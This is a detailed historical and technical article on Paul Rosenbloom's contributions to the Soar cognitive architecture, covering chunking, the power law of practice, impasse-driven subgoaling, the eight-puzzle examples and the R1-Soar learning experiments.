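# Paul Rosenbloom and the development of the Soar cognitive architecture

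## Rosenbloom's route to a theory of learning, 1976–1983

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of the fixed mechanisms of a mind, which its makers intended as a foundation for general intelligence. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, began building it in 1982 at Carnegie Mellon University with his doctoral student John Laird. Paul Rosenbloom, another of Newell's students, became Soar's third author. Most of the early publications carry all three names, so they do not show who contributed what. Laird and Newell designed the part of Soar that solves problems, and Laird led the programming. Rosenbloom brought a theory of learning from his doctoral thesis. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom*, he lists that learning mechanism with symbol systems, problem spaces and rules as the ideas that Soar combined.

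### Basic concepts

In his memoir, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) defines a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures that, when combined with skills and knowledge, yield a mind. Newell compared the architecture to a computer's hardware and the knowledge to its software. For example, the architecture includes the way short-term memory works but not the knowledge of how a knight moves in chess.

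Newell's architectures stored long-term knowledge as productions, which are if-then rules. A production system repeatedly matches its rules against a working memory, the short-term store of symbols that describes the current situation. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) reprints a toy example that Newell published in 1973. Working memory starts with five items, among them AA and (EE FF). Only rule 4 matches ("if AA is present, add CC and DD"), so it fires, and two old items drop out to make room. DD and (EE FF) now satisfy rule 3, which adds BB. Now all four rules match, including rule 1, which requires AA and BB and marks AA as old, and rule 2, which requires CC and BB and prints "HI". The system always fires the matching rule highest in the list, so rule 1 fires first. With AA marked as old, rule 1 no longer matches, and rule 2 prints "HI". The sequence results from matching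 four separate rules against working memory, without a program that lists the steps.

A problem space is a set of possible states and the operators that turn one state into another. Laird and Rosenbloom's example is a trip from Carnegie Mellon to an office in Menlo Park, California. The states are the places where the traveller might be, and the operators are walking, driving, flying and so on. The choice of space affects how hard a problem is to solve. The puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, is easier if the states include the carries between columns as well as the digits assigned so far.

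A weak method is a general search strategy that needs little knowledge of the task. One is means-ends analysis, which Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built into their General Problem Solver, a program they started in 1957. The program finds the most important difference between the present state and the goal and picks the operator that best reduces it. If a traveller in an office wants to reach Menlo Park, more than 2,000 miles away, that operator is a flight. The traveller must first get to the airport and buy a ticket, so these become subproblems, which the program tries to solve in the same way.

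### The Instructable Production System and XAPS

Rosenbloom came to Carnegie Mellon in 1976 with a degree in mathematical sciences from Stanford. Newell was on sabbatical, and Rosenbloom spent an unproductive first year on another researcher's project. In his second year he switched to working with Newell and joined the Instructable Production System project, which also included Laird.

The project had started in 1975 to find out whether anyone could build and run a system with tens of thousands of productions. By 1976 the group had concluded that a system could never reach that size with hand-written rules and would have to acquire all its knowledge from instruction. A person would explain a task in English, in this case job-shop scheduling, and the system would turn the explanation into rules. Productions seemed suited to this because a system can learn each one separately. Rosenbloom played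 a modest part, attending meetings and helping to program a small piece of an early version of OPS, the rule language underlying the system.

The group built many systems, but none could take general instructions and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". The group published one paper announcing the plan and another looking back on it, but no results in between. Rosenbloom thinks the goal was premature by decades. Laird and Rosenbloom also point to the lack of any organisation above the single rule. Frustration with this later led Newell back to problem spaces and weak methods. The project did produce OPS5, a widely used rule language on which Laird later rebuilt Soar.

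In 1978 Rosenbloom left Pittsburgh for a year in the psychology department of the University of California, San Diego, where he worked with Don Norman. He moved largely for personal reasons, but he arrived as Jay McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton were starting the work there that revived neural networks. Rosenbloom tried to combine what he saw with the rule systems he knew, which led to the first of three versions of XAPS, an "experimental activation-based production system".

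In XAPS, rules created symbols and steered a neural-like activation among them. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) describes the second version, Xaps2. Each component of an item in working memory had an activation value between −1 and 1. A positive value meant the component was active, a negative value meant it was inhibited, and zero meant it was unattended. On each cycle, every rule that had a match fired on its best match, judged by activation. The system then merged the effects of all the firings, weighting each by the activation that produced it.

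Rosenbloom came to think of unconstrained activation as a "morass". A programmer could sometimes get impressive behaviour from it, but usually got an uncontrollable mess. He concluded that programming by hand works with symbols, but that numerical activation needs an external constraint, either the laws of probability or a learning algorithm that fits the values to experience. Backpropagation, the algorithm that did this fitting for neural networks, became widely known only in 1986. When Rosenbloom returned to Pittsburgh in 1979, he had little idea where to take XAPS next.

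### The power law of practice

Newell had agreed to give a paper on human practice at a symposium in the spring of 1980, and he asked Rosenbloom to help. The paper became the first chapter of *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), edited by John Anderson. It examined a regularity that the psychologist Snoddy had found in 1926 in people learning to trace mazes seen in a mirror. Theorists had largely ignored it since. Newell wanted facts that would constrain a theory of the mind's architecture, and this regularity was a good candidate because it appeared in every kind of task.

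The power law of practice, in its simple form, is

T = BN^(−α)

where T is the time a person takes to perform the task, N is the number of times the person has performed it, B is the time on the first trial, and α is a constant that sets how fast the time falls. Taking logarithms gives log T = log B − α log N, so the law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. As an illustration with invented numbers, let B be 10 seconds and α be 0.4. The task then takes 10 seconds on trial 1, about 4.0 on trial 10, 1.6 on trial 100 and 0.6 on trial 1,000. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by the same 60 per cent, which means that the first nine repetitions save 6 seconds and the last 900 save less than one.

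For real data Newell and Rosenbloom used a fuller form:

T = A + B(N + E)^(−α)

Here A is the asymptote, the limit that the person's time approaches with practice, and E is the number of effective practice trials before the experiment. B now scales the part of the time that practice can remove. In the illustration, with A at zero, someone with E = 9 takes 4 seconds on the first recorded trial instead of 10.

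No standard statistical package existed, so Rosenbloom wrote one that searched the possible values of these constants for the best fit to each set of data. It did the same for rival curves, including exponentials and hyperbolas. The data came from 15 experiments ranging from motor skills to problem solving. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that the power function fitted better than the exponential in all 15.

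The chapter has more than 3,000 citations, and a journal published a special issue for the chapter's 25th anniversary. In his retrospective for that issue, *A cognitive odyssey*, Rosenbloom credits Newell with "just about all of the intellectual horsepower" and describes his own role as junior support.

### Chunking as the cause

A law that holds across so many tasks suggests a single mechanism, and Newell and Rosenbloom proposed chunking. Psychologists had used the word since the 1950s for the way people remember several items as one, such as the digits 1, 4, 9, 2 as a date. The chunking theory of learning extends this idea from remembering items to performing tasks. Rosenbloom and Newell state it in three assumptions: people process a chunk faster than they process its parts one by one, they acquire chunks at a constant average rate, and the larger a pattern is, the less often it recurs.

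The third assumption makes progress slow down. In a row of ten lights, each on or off, any two particular lights have four possible settings, so a chunk for one of those settings is useful on about a quarter of trials. A chunk for one setting of all ten lights is useful on about one trial in a thousand. Early chunks therefore become useful almost at once, while late ones are hardly ever useful, even though the learner acquires both at the same pace.

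The ten lights come from a 1963 experiment in which Robert Seibel had people press the button below each light that was on. Excluding the all-off case, there are 1,023 configurations, and his data, from more than 75,000 trials, follow a power law. Rosenbloom programmed the task in Xaps2. At first the model dealt with the lights one at a time. Whenever it attended to two patterns in succession within a trial, the architecture joined them into a chunk made of three new productions: one to recognise the combined pattern of lights, one to map it to a pattern of buttons, and one to unpack that into key presses.

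The full model was so slow that Rosenbloom and Newell ran it for only nine trials, with five lights. For the long run they wrote a simpler program that estimated the length of each trial as 13 cycles plus 31 for every pattern used. A trial that needs five patterns takes 168 cycles, and one that needs a single pattern takes 44. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the estimates fell along a power curve, but only after Rosenbloom and Newell slowed the learning by hand. If the model had learned at every opportunity, it would have mastered all 1,023 configurations in three or four passes, far faster than any human, so they let it learn a chunk on only one opportunity in a hundred. The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power law, but it is weaker evidence that chunking is why human learning follows one.

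### Is the law an artefact of averaging?

The main objection to the power law itself is that averaging exponential learning curves can produce something close to a power curve. Under an exponential curve, each trial achieves a constant share of the remaining improvement. Under a power curve that share shrinks with practice. With α at 0.4, it is 4 per cent at trial 10 and 0.4 per cent at trial 100. If two people have equal room for improvement and both learn exponentially, one at 10 per cent a trial and the other at 1 per cent, their average starts out improving at 5.5 per cent a trial. After 50 trials the fast learner has almost finished, and the average improves at only 1.1 per cent a trial, although neither person's rate has changed.

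Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort pressed this point in 2000. They fitted curves separately to each person and condition in 17 data sets, found that the exponential did better in the majority of cases, and proposed repealing the power law. Evans and colleagues, who include all three, returned to the same data in 2018 and added one more set. They wanted to rule out the possibility that the exponential had won only because it is the more flexible curve, so they compared the candidates on how well each should predict data left out of the fit. They also allowed for a slow start:

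T = A + B(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

In this formula, A is again the asymptote, B is the total improvement available, r is the learning rate, and τ is the delay. When τ is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential. This delayed exponential fit best in a clear majority of the tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports a similar gap between groups and individuals in four tasks, where the group averages followed smooth power curves but the individual learners' curves looked considerably different. It warns, though, that only a very large number of observations can separate real jumps in a curve from noise.

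The evidence for individuals now favours the critics, though much of it comes from one group of researchers. The complaint about averaging does not apply to every curve in the 1981 chapter, since the first, Snoddy's, comes from a single person. But the chunking theory loses some of its support. Its assumption that large patterns are rare was meant to explain why learning slows relative to what remains to be learned, and if most individuals learn at a constant relative rate, there is less to explain. A slow start also fits badly with a theory in which the earliest chunks are the most useful. However, chunking can be useful in a machine without the power law, and some psychologists attribute the slow start to a switch from working out an answer to retrieving it from memory, which is very close to what chunking became in Rosenbloom's next architecture.

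### Xaps3 and the thesis

Rosenbloom struggled to get the mechanism into an architecture at all. Chunking in Xaps2 suited one kind of task, and he wanted a version that would work on any task without a programmer deciding what to learn. He says it was easy to build a rule that did in one step what had previously taken several, but hard to get the architecture to build the right rules at the right times and then use them in place of the original processing. For at least a year he made essentially no progress. Newell put up with this while Rosenbloom paced his office, walked around a nearby park, and put his energy into Iago, a program for the board game Othello that reached world-championship level.

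The answer was to tie learning to impasses, points at which the available knowledge does not settle the next decision. Suppose a system has to add 7 and 5 but has no rule that gives the sum. It can count up from 7 to 12, then store a new rule: if the goal is to add 7 and 5, the answer is 12. The impasse shows that knowledge is missing, and resolving it supplies the content of the rule. The next time the same goal comes up, the rule fires and there is no impasse. The same method applies outside arithmetic. Rosenbloom calls tying learning to impasses the first major architectural insight of his career, and says that Newell guided the process but that the result was his own.

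Xaps3, which worked this way, had goals and a restricted form of impasse but, despite the "a" in its name, no activation. Rosenbloom dropped activation because in Xaps2 it had been hidden from the knowledge and skills running on the architecture. His trouble with chunking in that system had led him to the principle that an architecture should not base its decisions on information that the knowledge and skills running on it cannot access.

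Chunking became central to Rosenbloom's 1983 thesis, which his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) lists as *The Chunking of Goal Hierarchies: A Model of Practice and Stimulus-Response Compatibility*. Stimulus-response compatibility refers to the fact that people respond faster and make fewer errors when controls match what they control. For example, a lift with its "up" button above its "down" button is easier to call than one with the buttons reversed. Rosenbloom noticed that he could predict the differences in response time across many such experiments by writing a simple program for each arrangement and counting its steps. He then recast these programs as hierarchies of goals, which Xaps3 could run and learn from. With no further work, Xaps3 modelled the effect of practice on both good and bad arrangements.

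Xaps3 used its rules and impasses for learning and was never a general problem solver. Meanwhile, Laird and Newell had written the first Soar on top of a modified Xaps2. It was a general problem solver, but it did not learn because they could not use Xaps2's task-specific chunking.

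## How Soar solves problems and learns, 1982–1985

In 1983 Rosenbloom was about to accept a post at Berkeley when Newell suggested that he stay at Carnegie Mellon and work on Soar with him and Laird. He agreed, and the three combined the learning mechanism of Xaps3 with Soar's problem solver. Rosenbloom writes that the two systems fitted together because both used rules and impasses, although Soar's impasses were much more general.

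### Who contributed what

Laird and Newell had built the problem solver in two stages. They began with the universal weak method, a design in which one system follows many search strategies, depending on its knowledge. In his 1984 thesis, Laird then added universal subgoaling, in which the architecture itself creates a subgoal for every impasse. Soar was originally an acronym for "State, Operator And Result".

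Laird later moved Soar from Xaps2 to a modified OPS5. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) reported in *SOAR* that the system had about 255 kilobytes of Lisp code, of which 70 were unmodified OPS5, 30 were modified OPS5 and 155 were new.

Chunking was added to Soar in early 1984, according to *Varieties of learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987). Rosenbloom calls the implementation Laird's "baby", but both men contributed ideas. Their first paper with Newell on chunking in Soar, *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1984), demonstrated it on the eight puzzle, tic-tac-toe and part of the work of R1, a program that configured computers. The same year, Rosenbloom left for Stanford and Laird for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Newell had such high hopes for Soar that he told them staying in Pittsburgh was in the national interest.

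Rosenbloom liked the simplicity of the merged system. It had one form of long-term memory, one way to make decisions and one way to learn. This uniformity was a principle of the early design.

### The decision cycle

The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank cell on a three-by-three board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. Laird and his co-authors use this problem:

```
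Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

The states of the problem space are arrangements of the tiles, and the operators are moves. From the start, three moves are possible: the 6 can go down, the 5 can go left, or the 7 can go right.

Soar's working memory contains facts about the puzzle and a structure called a context, which has slots for the current goal, problem space, state and operator. Soar works on a problem by filling and refilling these slots, and each attempt to fill or refill them is called a decision cycle.

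The cycle starts with an elaboration phase, in which all the rules that match working memory fire in parallel. The facts they add may cause more rules to match, setting off another wave of firings, and this continues until no rule is left to fire, usually in fewer than ten waves. Rules can add to working memory but cannot change or delete what is there, which prevents parallel firings from overwriting each other. Soar does not have to pick one matching rule at a time, as Newell's toy system of 1973 did, because firing a rule does not commit the system to any action.

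Instead, some rules add preferences, which are symbols that rate a candidate for a slot. A preference can mark a candidate as acceptable, rejected, best, worst or indifferent, or as better than, worse than or indifferent to another candidate. When the rules have finished, a fixed decision procedure examines the slots, starting with the highest goal. For each slot it does the following:

1. It collects the candidates that have an acceptable preference and no reject preference.
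2. It removes every candidate that another one dominates. Candidate x dominates y if x is better than y and y is not also better than x.
3. If one candidate remains, it wins. If several remain and all are indifferent to one another, the procedure keeps the current choice if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

The procedure has to handle contradictions because each rule contributes its preferences independently. If one rule makes a move acceptable and another rejects it, the rejection prevails. The procedure also makes no assumptions when preferences are missing. If no rule has compared two moves, for example, Soar does not treat them as equally good. It picks at random only when it has positive knowledge that the choice does not matter.

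In the eight puzzle, the first cycle selects the problem space and the second selects the starting state. In the third cycle, a rule creates the three possible moves and marks each as acceptable. If no other rule ranks them, all three pass the second step of the decision procedure but fail the third. The procedure then cannot fill the operator slot, so Soar reaches an impasse.

### Impasses and subgoals

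Soar distinguishes four kinds of impasse. A set of 52 general-purpose rules provides a default response to each, which more specific knowledge can override.

| Impasse | When it arises | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several candidates remain, and the preferences neither rank them nor make them indifferent | Evaluate the candidates and compare them |
| Conflict | The preferences make x better than y and also y better than x | Evaluate the candidates and compare them |
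| No-change | Every slot keeps its current value, for example because no rule can carry out the selected operator | For an operator, look for a state where it applies; for other slots, reject the choice above |
| Rejection | Rules have rejected the current choice and no other candidate remains | Reject the choice above, for example by giving up a state that offers no good moves |

In every case the architecture creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. The subgoal has its own context, with empty slots for a problem space, a state and an operator, and a record of what went wrong and which candidates were involved. Ordinary decision cycles then fill these slots. If one of those decisions also fails, the architecture creates another subgoal below the first.

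Every subgoal in Soar comes from an impasse, and rules cannot create goals. Any decision can lead to an impasse, including the choice of problem space, which is why Laird called the scheme universal. It lets Soar apply its full problem-solving ability to deciding how to proceed as well as to the task itself. When Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) wrote *Chunking in Soar*, ties and operators that no rule could carry out were common impasses, but no task had yet produced a conflict.

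In the eight puzzle, the three unranked moves cause a tie. The default rules choose a problem space for comparing candidates, where each operator evaluates one candidate. Soar creates three of these operators, one for each move. The default rules make them indifferent, because otherwise choosing which move to evaluate first would cause another tie, and so on without end.

Suppose Soar starts by evaluating the move that takes the 6 down. No rule can compute the value of the move directly, so a no-change impasse follows, with a second subgoal below the first. Here the default is to look ahead. Soar selects the eight-puzzle space and the starting state again, tries the move and gets a new position. A rule specific to the puzzle then scores it:

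- 1 if the tile has moved into its goal cell
- −1 if it has moved out of its goal cell
- 0 if it was out of place before and still is

The move puts the 6 in its goal cell, the middle of the bottom row, so it scores 1. This score resolves the no-change impasse, and the lower subgoal ends. Soar then evaluates the other two moves the same way. They would take the 5 and the 7 out of their goal cells, so each scores −1.

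Further rules turn the scores into preferences, which rank moving the 6 above both alternatives and mark the alternatives as indifferent to each other. These preferences break the tie, so Soar removes the remaining subgoal and moves the 6 in the original problem space.

A subgoal can end before its work is finished. If the first evaluation had produced a best preference for one move, the decision procedure would have selected that move at once and dropped the other evaluations. More generally, any change to the slot that caused the impasse, or to a slot above it, removes the subgoal and everything below it. Soar then deletes the facts that only those subgoals used and keeps the results. Soar does not distinguish between a subgoal that succeeds and one that ends because a higher choice has changed.

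Soar can also resolve a tie by using other knowledge instead of looking ahead. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, describe a model of a baseball pitcher that cannot decide between a curve ball and a fast ball. In the subgoal, the model recalls a windy game in which a fast ball to a left-handed batter led to a home run, so it prefers the curve ball. The architecture handles this tie exactly as it handles the one in the puzzle, but the subgoal uses a different problem space.

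### Search strategies without separate programs

After the first move, the blank is in the centre of the board and four moves are possible. Moving the 8 down or the 1 right scores 0, while moving the 4 left or the 6 back up scores −1. The two moves that score 0 are therefore indifferent, and Soar picks one at random. Only moving the 8 is part of the shortest solution, but Soar cannot tell this from the scores.

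```
After 6 down     After 8 down
2 8 3            2 _ 3
1 _ 4            1 8 4
7 6 5            7 6 5
```

Steepest-ascent hill climbing is a weak method that repeatedly takes the move with the best immediate score. A conventional program would contain a procedure for it, procedures for other methods, and a way to choose among them. Soar needs only a rule for scoring positions and rules for preferring moves with better scores. The problem space and the default rules already supply the rest, such as the moves themselves and the need to choose one.

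Different knowledge produces a different method. If Soar can recognise the goal but cannot score other positions, looking ahead leads to another tie, which makes it look further ahead, producing a depth-first search. In a two-player game, knowing that an opponent makes every other move leads to minimax, which chooses each side's best move in turn. A rule that gives a best preference to any move that puts a tile in its goal cell produces a form of means-ends analysis. With that rule, Soar immediately selects the move that takes the 6 down at the start of the puzzle, so the tie there never occurs.

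This is what Laird and Newell meant by a universal weak method. They and their colleagues reproduced about 30 methods in various versions of Soar. Most of these implementations would work on any suitable task, but a few, including one of a simple kind of analogy, worked on only one task.

The methods depend on rules as well as the architecture. The default rules arrange the lookahead, and in the puzzle a programmer wrote the rule that scores positions. Soar doesn't need a separate procedure for each method or a decision in advance about which one to use. This also makes learning easier, since adding a single rule can change how Soar searches without anyone rewriting a program.

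### From a subgoal to a new rule

Soar kept Xaps3's principle of storing what resolved an impasse as a new rule, but the mechanism changed in the merger. Xaps3 still built each chunk from three rules, as Xaps2 had, and learned only from goals with no unlearned subgoals beneath them. Soar could build a chunk as a single rule and learn from every subgoal, although users could restore the older restriction. More importantly, a chunk in Soar prevented the subgoal from arising, whereas a chunk in Xaps3 supplied the result of a goal that already existed.

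The subgoal that evaluated moving the 6 shows how chunking works.

Soar first identifies the subgoal's result, which is what the subgoal contributed to the goals above it. Here the result is the score of 1, which becomes the action of the new rule. The new position that Soar created while looking ahead is not a result, because it belongs only to the subgoal.

**Tracing the conditions.** While it works on a subgoal, Soar records which facts each rule matched and which facts it added. It now works backwards from the score. The score depended on the 6 being in its goal cell in the new position. That in turn depended on two facts that existed before the subgoal: the 6 was next to the blank, and the blank was in the 6's goal cell. These two facts become conditions of the new rule. The new rule leaves out the positions of the other tiles because they had no effect on the score. It also leaves out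 the number 6, because Soar checked only that the tile next to the blank was the one that the goal put in the blank's cell.

**Replacing objects with variables.** Working memory gives each object a temporary label, such as T2 for the tile and C2 for the blank's cell. A rule containing these labels would never match again, so Soar replaces each one with its own variable throughout the rule. Constants such as "eight-puzzle" and "blank" remain. Different variables must match different objects, which can make the rule too narrow, since two objects that were distinct in the example may not need to be.

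Finally, Soar reorders the conditions so that it can match the rule faster. It also separates out any copying of unchanged facts. A chunk that carried out a whole move, for example, would have to copy the positions of seven tiles, and seven interchangeable conditions for this could match the same board in 7! (5,040) ways. Soar avoids this by creating a separate rule that copies one tile's position at a time.

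In plain English, the rule that Laird and his co-authors print is:

> If Soar is evaluating an eight puzzle move that would slide a tile into the blank cell next to it, and the goal has that tile in that cell, then give the move a score of 1.

This rule can be useful later in the same puzzle. Suppose Soar randomly chooses to move the 8 down. The blank is now in the middle of the top row, where the 2 belongs, and the 2 is immediately to its left. The tile, the direction and the part of the board are different, but the rule still matches. As soon as Soar starts to evaluate moving the 2, the rule supplies the score, so no impasse occurs and Soar does not need to try the move first.

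The rule produces a score rather than a preference, so it does not by itself prevent a tie between moves. But Soar also learns rules when it resolves a tie. These rules compare the current position with the goal and create preferences directly. If these preferences rank the moves in a later position, Soar selects one without evaluating any of them.

In the version of Soar that Laird and his co-authors described in 1985, a chunk's conditions included every earlier fact that the rules in the subgoal had matched, even on paths that did not lead to the result. This made some chunks needlessly narrow. Finding the conditions by tracing back from the result was still experimental then, but it had become the standard method by the 1987 paper.

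How widely a chunk applies also depends on how the programmer describes the task. In his work on the eight puzzle, the computer scientist Richard Korf represented a position as a list of locations, first for tile 1, then for tile 2, and so on. Laird and colleagues point out that a program using this list cannot look up a location without also specifying which tile is there. A chunk learned from moving the 6 would therefore apply only to the 6. Soar's version represents tiles, cells and the links between them as separate objects, so a chunk learned from moving the 6 also works for the 2.

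Chunking also preserves any errors in the knowledge it draws on. After the first move, the scoring rule gives the same score to moving the 8 and moving the 1. Soar can learn to make that judgement without looking ahead, but it will still choose the wrong move half the time.

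## Tests, books and the claim to a unified theory, 1986–1995

The first book on Soar, *Universal Subgoaling and Chunking* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986), came out in April 1986. It combined three existing texts in 314 pages. Rosenbloom describes this as "stapling" together Laird's thesis, his own thesis and the short paper of 1984. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, Newell had produced his own thesis in much the same way in 1957.

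Laird argues for universal subgoaling in his part, and Rosenbloom argues in his that chunking explains the effects of practice. But Xaps3 relied on goal hierarchies fixed beforehand, so only the third and shortest part describes a system that both creates its own goals and learns from them. There Laird and colleagues reported that chunking sped up repeated tasks, carried over to new situations and produced new strategies, but they had tried only three tasks. Two journal articles from 1986 and 1987 gave much fuller evidence.

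### What a general learning mechanism has to do

In the 1986 article, Laird and colleagues set four requirements for a general learning mechanism. It should improve performance on every task the system can do. It should be able to use any kind of knowledge, including examples, instructions, hints and the system's own experience. It should improve every part of the system, because the parts that could not improve would eventually take most of the effort. What it learns in one situation should also help in others.

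Other researchers had tried to meet such requirements with more complex approaches to learning. John Anderson's ACT*, a rival cognitive architecture, had six learning mechanisms. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, the project on which Rosenbloom had spent his first year at Carnegie Mellon, used problem solving to work out how to improve itself. Soar had one fixed learning mechanism, which recorded experience without reasoning about what to learn. Laird and his co-authors conceded that it was not obvious in advance that such a simple mechanism would be enough.

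The 1987 article lists 24 tasks that Soar had performed. Thirteen were standard puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and five were small routine jobs, such as finding the root of an equation. Three were partial versions of existing expert systems, and the other three were small demonstrations of language parsing, concept learning and theorem proving. Chunking worked on all of them without modification, which largely meets the first requirement. But Laird and colleagues had studied learning in detail on only four: the eight puzzle, tic-tac-toe, computer configuration and a technique called macro-operators. They also thought it "not entirely surprising" that Soar could do the tasks, since its mechanisms were variants of ones that had succeeded elsewhere in AI.

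### R1-Soar

The most demanding test was R1-Soar, which reproduced part of R1, the expert system Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how the parts of a customer's computer should fit together. R1 had 3,300 rules and a database of more than 7,000 component descriptions, and it searched very little because its rules usually determined the next step. The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16 per cent of what R1 did and the second about 25 per cent. This included the most complex part of the job, assigning circuit modules to the backplanes they plug into while allowing for power and cabling.

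The experiment began with a version of 232 rules that included the possible steps and the goal but no advice about which steps were sensible. The experimenters then added two rules of advice, and later eight more, which gave it as much guidance as R1 had. They ran each version on the same small configuration task.

| Advice rules written by hand | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Chunks learned | Decisions after learning |
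|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

With no advice, chunking cut the number of decisions by 72 per cent on the first attempt, because rules Soar learned early in the task were useful later in it. The ten hand-written rules cut it further, to 150. Chunking needed many more rules to do the same kind of work because each chunk was more specific than a hand-written rule. The drop to seven decisions, the minimum for this task, is less impressive than it looks because Soar was repeating a task it had just solved.

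A larger test used the second version, which had 27 advice rules, on 15 typical orders. Soar learned only from subgoals that had no further subgoals beneath them, and it kept its chunks from one order to the next. On the first pass with learning on, it needed 14 per cent fewer decisions on average than without learning. When the experimenters turned learning off and reran the same orders, the reduction was 49 per cent. There was no further improvement during a second learning pass, but a final run afterwards took 84 per cent fewer decisions than the original one. By then Soar had added 130 chunks to its original 314 rules.

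The 14 per cent is the most informative of these figures, because the later passes all used orders that Soar had already configured. Even that saving came mainly from learning within a single order. Learning from one order had little effect on the next, and was sometimes harmful because a few chunks applied too widely and misdirected the search. Other chunks were too narrow, because many of the original rules they were built from tested for a particular number where they could have compared two values. A company with a stream of new orders would therefore have gained far less than 84 per cent. The problem-solving side of the experiment had more practical influence, as Digital was already using the problem structure worked out for R1-Soar to help revise R1.

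### Transfer in the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle showed transfer more clearly. On one problem, Soar examined 20 positions without learning, 15 while learning and 10 when it tried the same problem again. The experimenters then started afresh and had Soar learn from a problem with a different start and goal. When it returned to the first problem with learning switched off, it examined 16 positions instead of 20. Learning from one problem had helped with another, though this is only one pair of problems.

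The strongest case for transfer involved macro-operators, which are sequences of moves stored as a single move. Richard Korf had shown how to solve any eight puzzle with a table of them. A player first puts the blank in its correct cell, then tile 1, then tile 2, and so on. For each stage, the table gives a sequence for every wrong cell where the next piece might be. The sequence may disturb the pieces already in place but must put them back by the end. The table needs 35 sequences because the blank can start in eight wrong cells, tile 1 in seven, and so on down to two for tile 6. After that, the last two tiles are already in place if the puzzle is solvable.

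Soar learned these sequences by solving each stage as a subgoal. It stored each sequence as separate rules that each choose the next move in a particular situation, whereas Korf's program stored a sequence as one unit. Soar's sequences could therefore share rules. When the board was described as a plain grid of numbered cells, Soar needed 112 rules for the whole table, compared with 170 without sharing. When the description also recorded how the tiles lay relative to one another and to their goal cells, it needed only 61. With this second description, a rule learned in one corner of the board also worked in another, even when the pattern was rotated or reflected, and for different goal positions.

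This is real generalisation, and it took no special mechanism. But a person had chosen the stages and the description of the board, and the better description cut the number of rules by nearly half. Soar could not invent either for itself. Laird and his co-authors included the creation of new representations in their list of what was missing, along with:

- deliberate planning
- taking on new tasks without a programmer
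- learning from instruction, examples or reading
- recovering from chunks that were too general
- interacting with an outside environment
- using complex analogies

They wrote that until Soar could do all of this, nobody could be sure the architecture was complete or stable. Some of the gaps narrowed quickly. By the early 1990s, project members had published several papers on planning, in which Soar had no planning module and chunking stored a plan piecemeal as rules.

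### Learning facts

Soar fell furthest short of the requirement that it learn from any kind of knowledge. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, classed chunking as a form of explanation-based learning, in which a program solves one example, works out which features mattered and stores the result as a general rule. Such a rule makes a system faster, but the system could already have derived everything in it. A new telephone number, by contrast, cannot be derived from what the system already knows.

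Chunking seemed unable to store a fact of this kind. Suppose a user tells Soar that Ann's extension is 42, and Soar copies the fact in a subgoal to remember it. The copy depends on what the user said, so the user's statement becomes a condition of the chunk. The new rule amounts to "if someone says that Ann's extension is 42, then Ann's extension is 42". It can help Soar recognise the number but not recall it when someone later asks for it.

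In 1987 Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell found a way round this, which they called data chunking. Soar builds the number from digits it already knows, rather than copying it, and uses the number it has been told only to decide which digits to prefer. When Soar traces the result backwards to find the chunk's conditions, it follows the rules that produced the digits and ignores the preferences that guided the choice. The number it was told is therefore not one of the conditions, and the chunk becomes "if the question is Ann's extension, the answer is 42".

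The three demonstrated the idea on simple tests of recognition and recall, the first time chunking had given Soar information that did not follow from its existing knowledge. Rosenbloom regards data chunking as perhaps the most unexpected form of learning to come out of the architecture, because it required no new mechanism. But it was an indirect way to store something as simple as a number. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird concluded that Soar adequately handled knowledge of how to do things, but that "significant questions" remained about facts and memories of particular events. They traced these questions mainly to the rule that all learning must occur through chunking. Laird later replaced data chunking with separate memories for facts.

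### Overgeneral and expensive chunks

Data chunking depends on leaving preferences out of chunks, but this also causes errors. The omission is safe as long as the preferences affect only how quickly Soar finds an answer. If they affect whether the answer is right, the chunk lacks a condition it needs. Suppose Soar considers walking and driving to a shop, and a rule creates a preference for driving because the car has fuel. The resulting chunk may be simply "to get to the shop, drive", and it will fire even when the tank is empty.

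One remedy relies on the programmer to write the task so that the rules that produce an answer include everything essential to getting it right, which ensures that the trace includes it too. Laird proposed another in 1988. Soar can add rules but cannot edit or delete them, so a bad chunk stays in memory permanently. Under Laird's scheme, when Soar detects an error, it deliberately reconsiders its decisions, reevaluates the alternatives and learns new chunks that overrule the faulty one, for example by rejecting the choice it recommends. This works within the original design, but Soar must first detect the error, and each correction gives it more rules to match.

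The time needed to match rules was a separate problem. The R1-Soar results all count decisions, but a decision takes longer when its rules are slow to match. In 1990 Milind Tambe, a doctoral student whom Rosenbloom later co-advised, published a study of this problem with Newell and Rosenbloom. They called a chunk expensive if it took so long to match that learning it could slow the system overall.

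For example, suppose Soar is finding routes on a map where every place has four neighbours. A chunk for a journey of six steps may contain six conditions, each requiring one place to be next to another. To match them, Soar may have to follow four links from the starting point, four from each of those places, and so on, which gives up to 4⁶ (4,096) partial matches. Soar used its knowledge to avoid most of these routes when it first solved the problem, but the chunk doesn't include that knowledge, and Soar has to match the chunk whenever a similar situation comes up.

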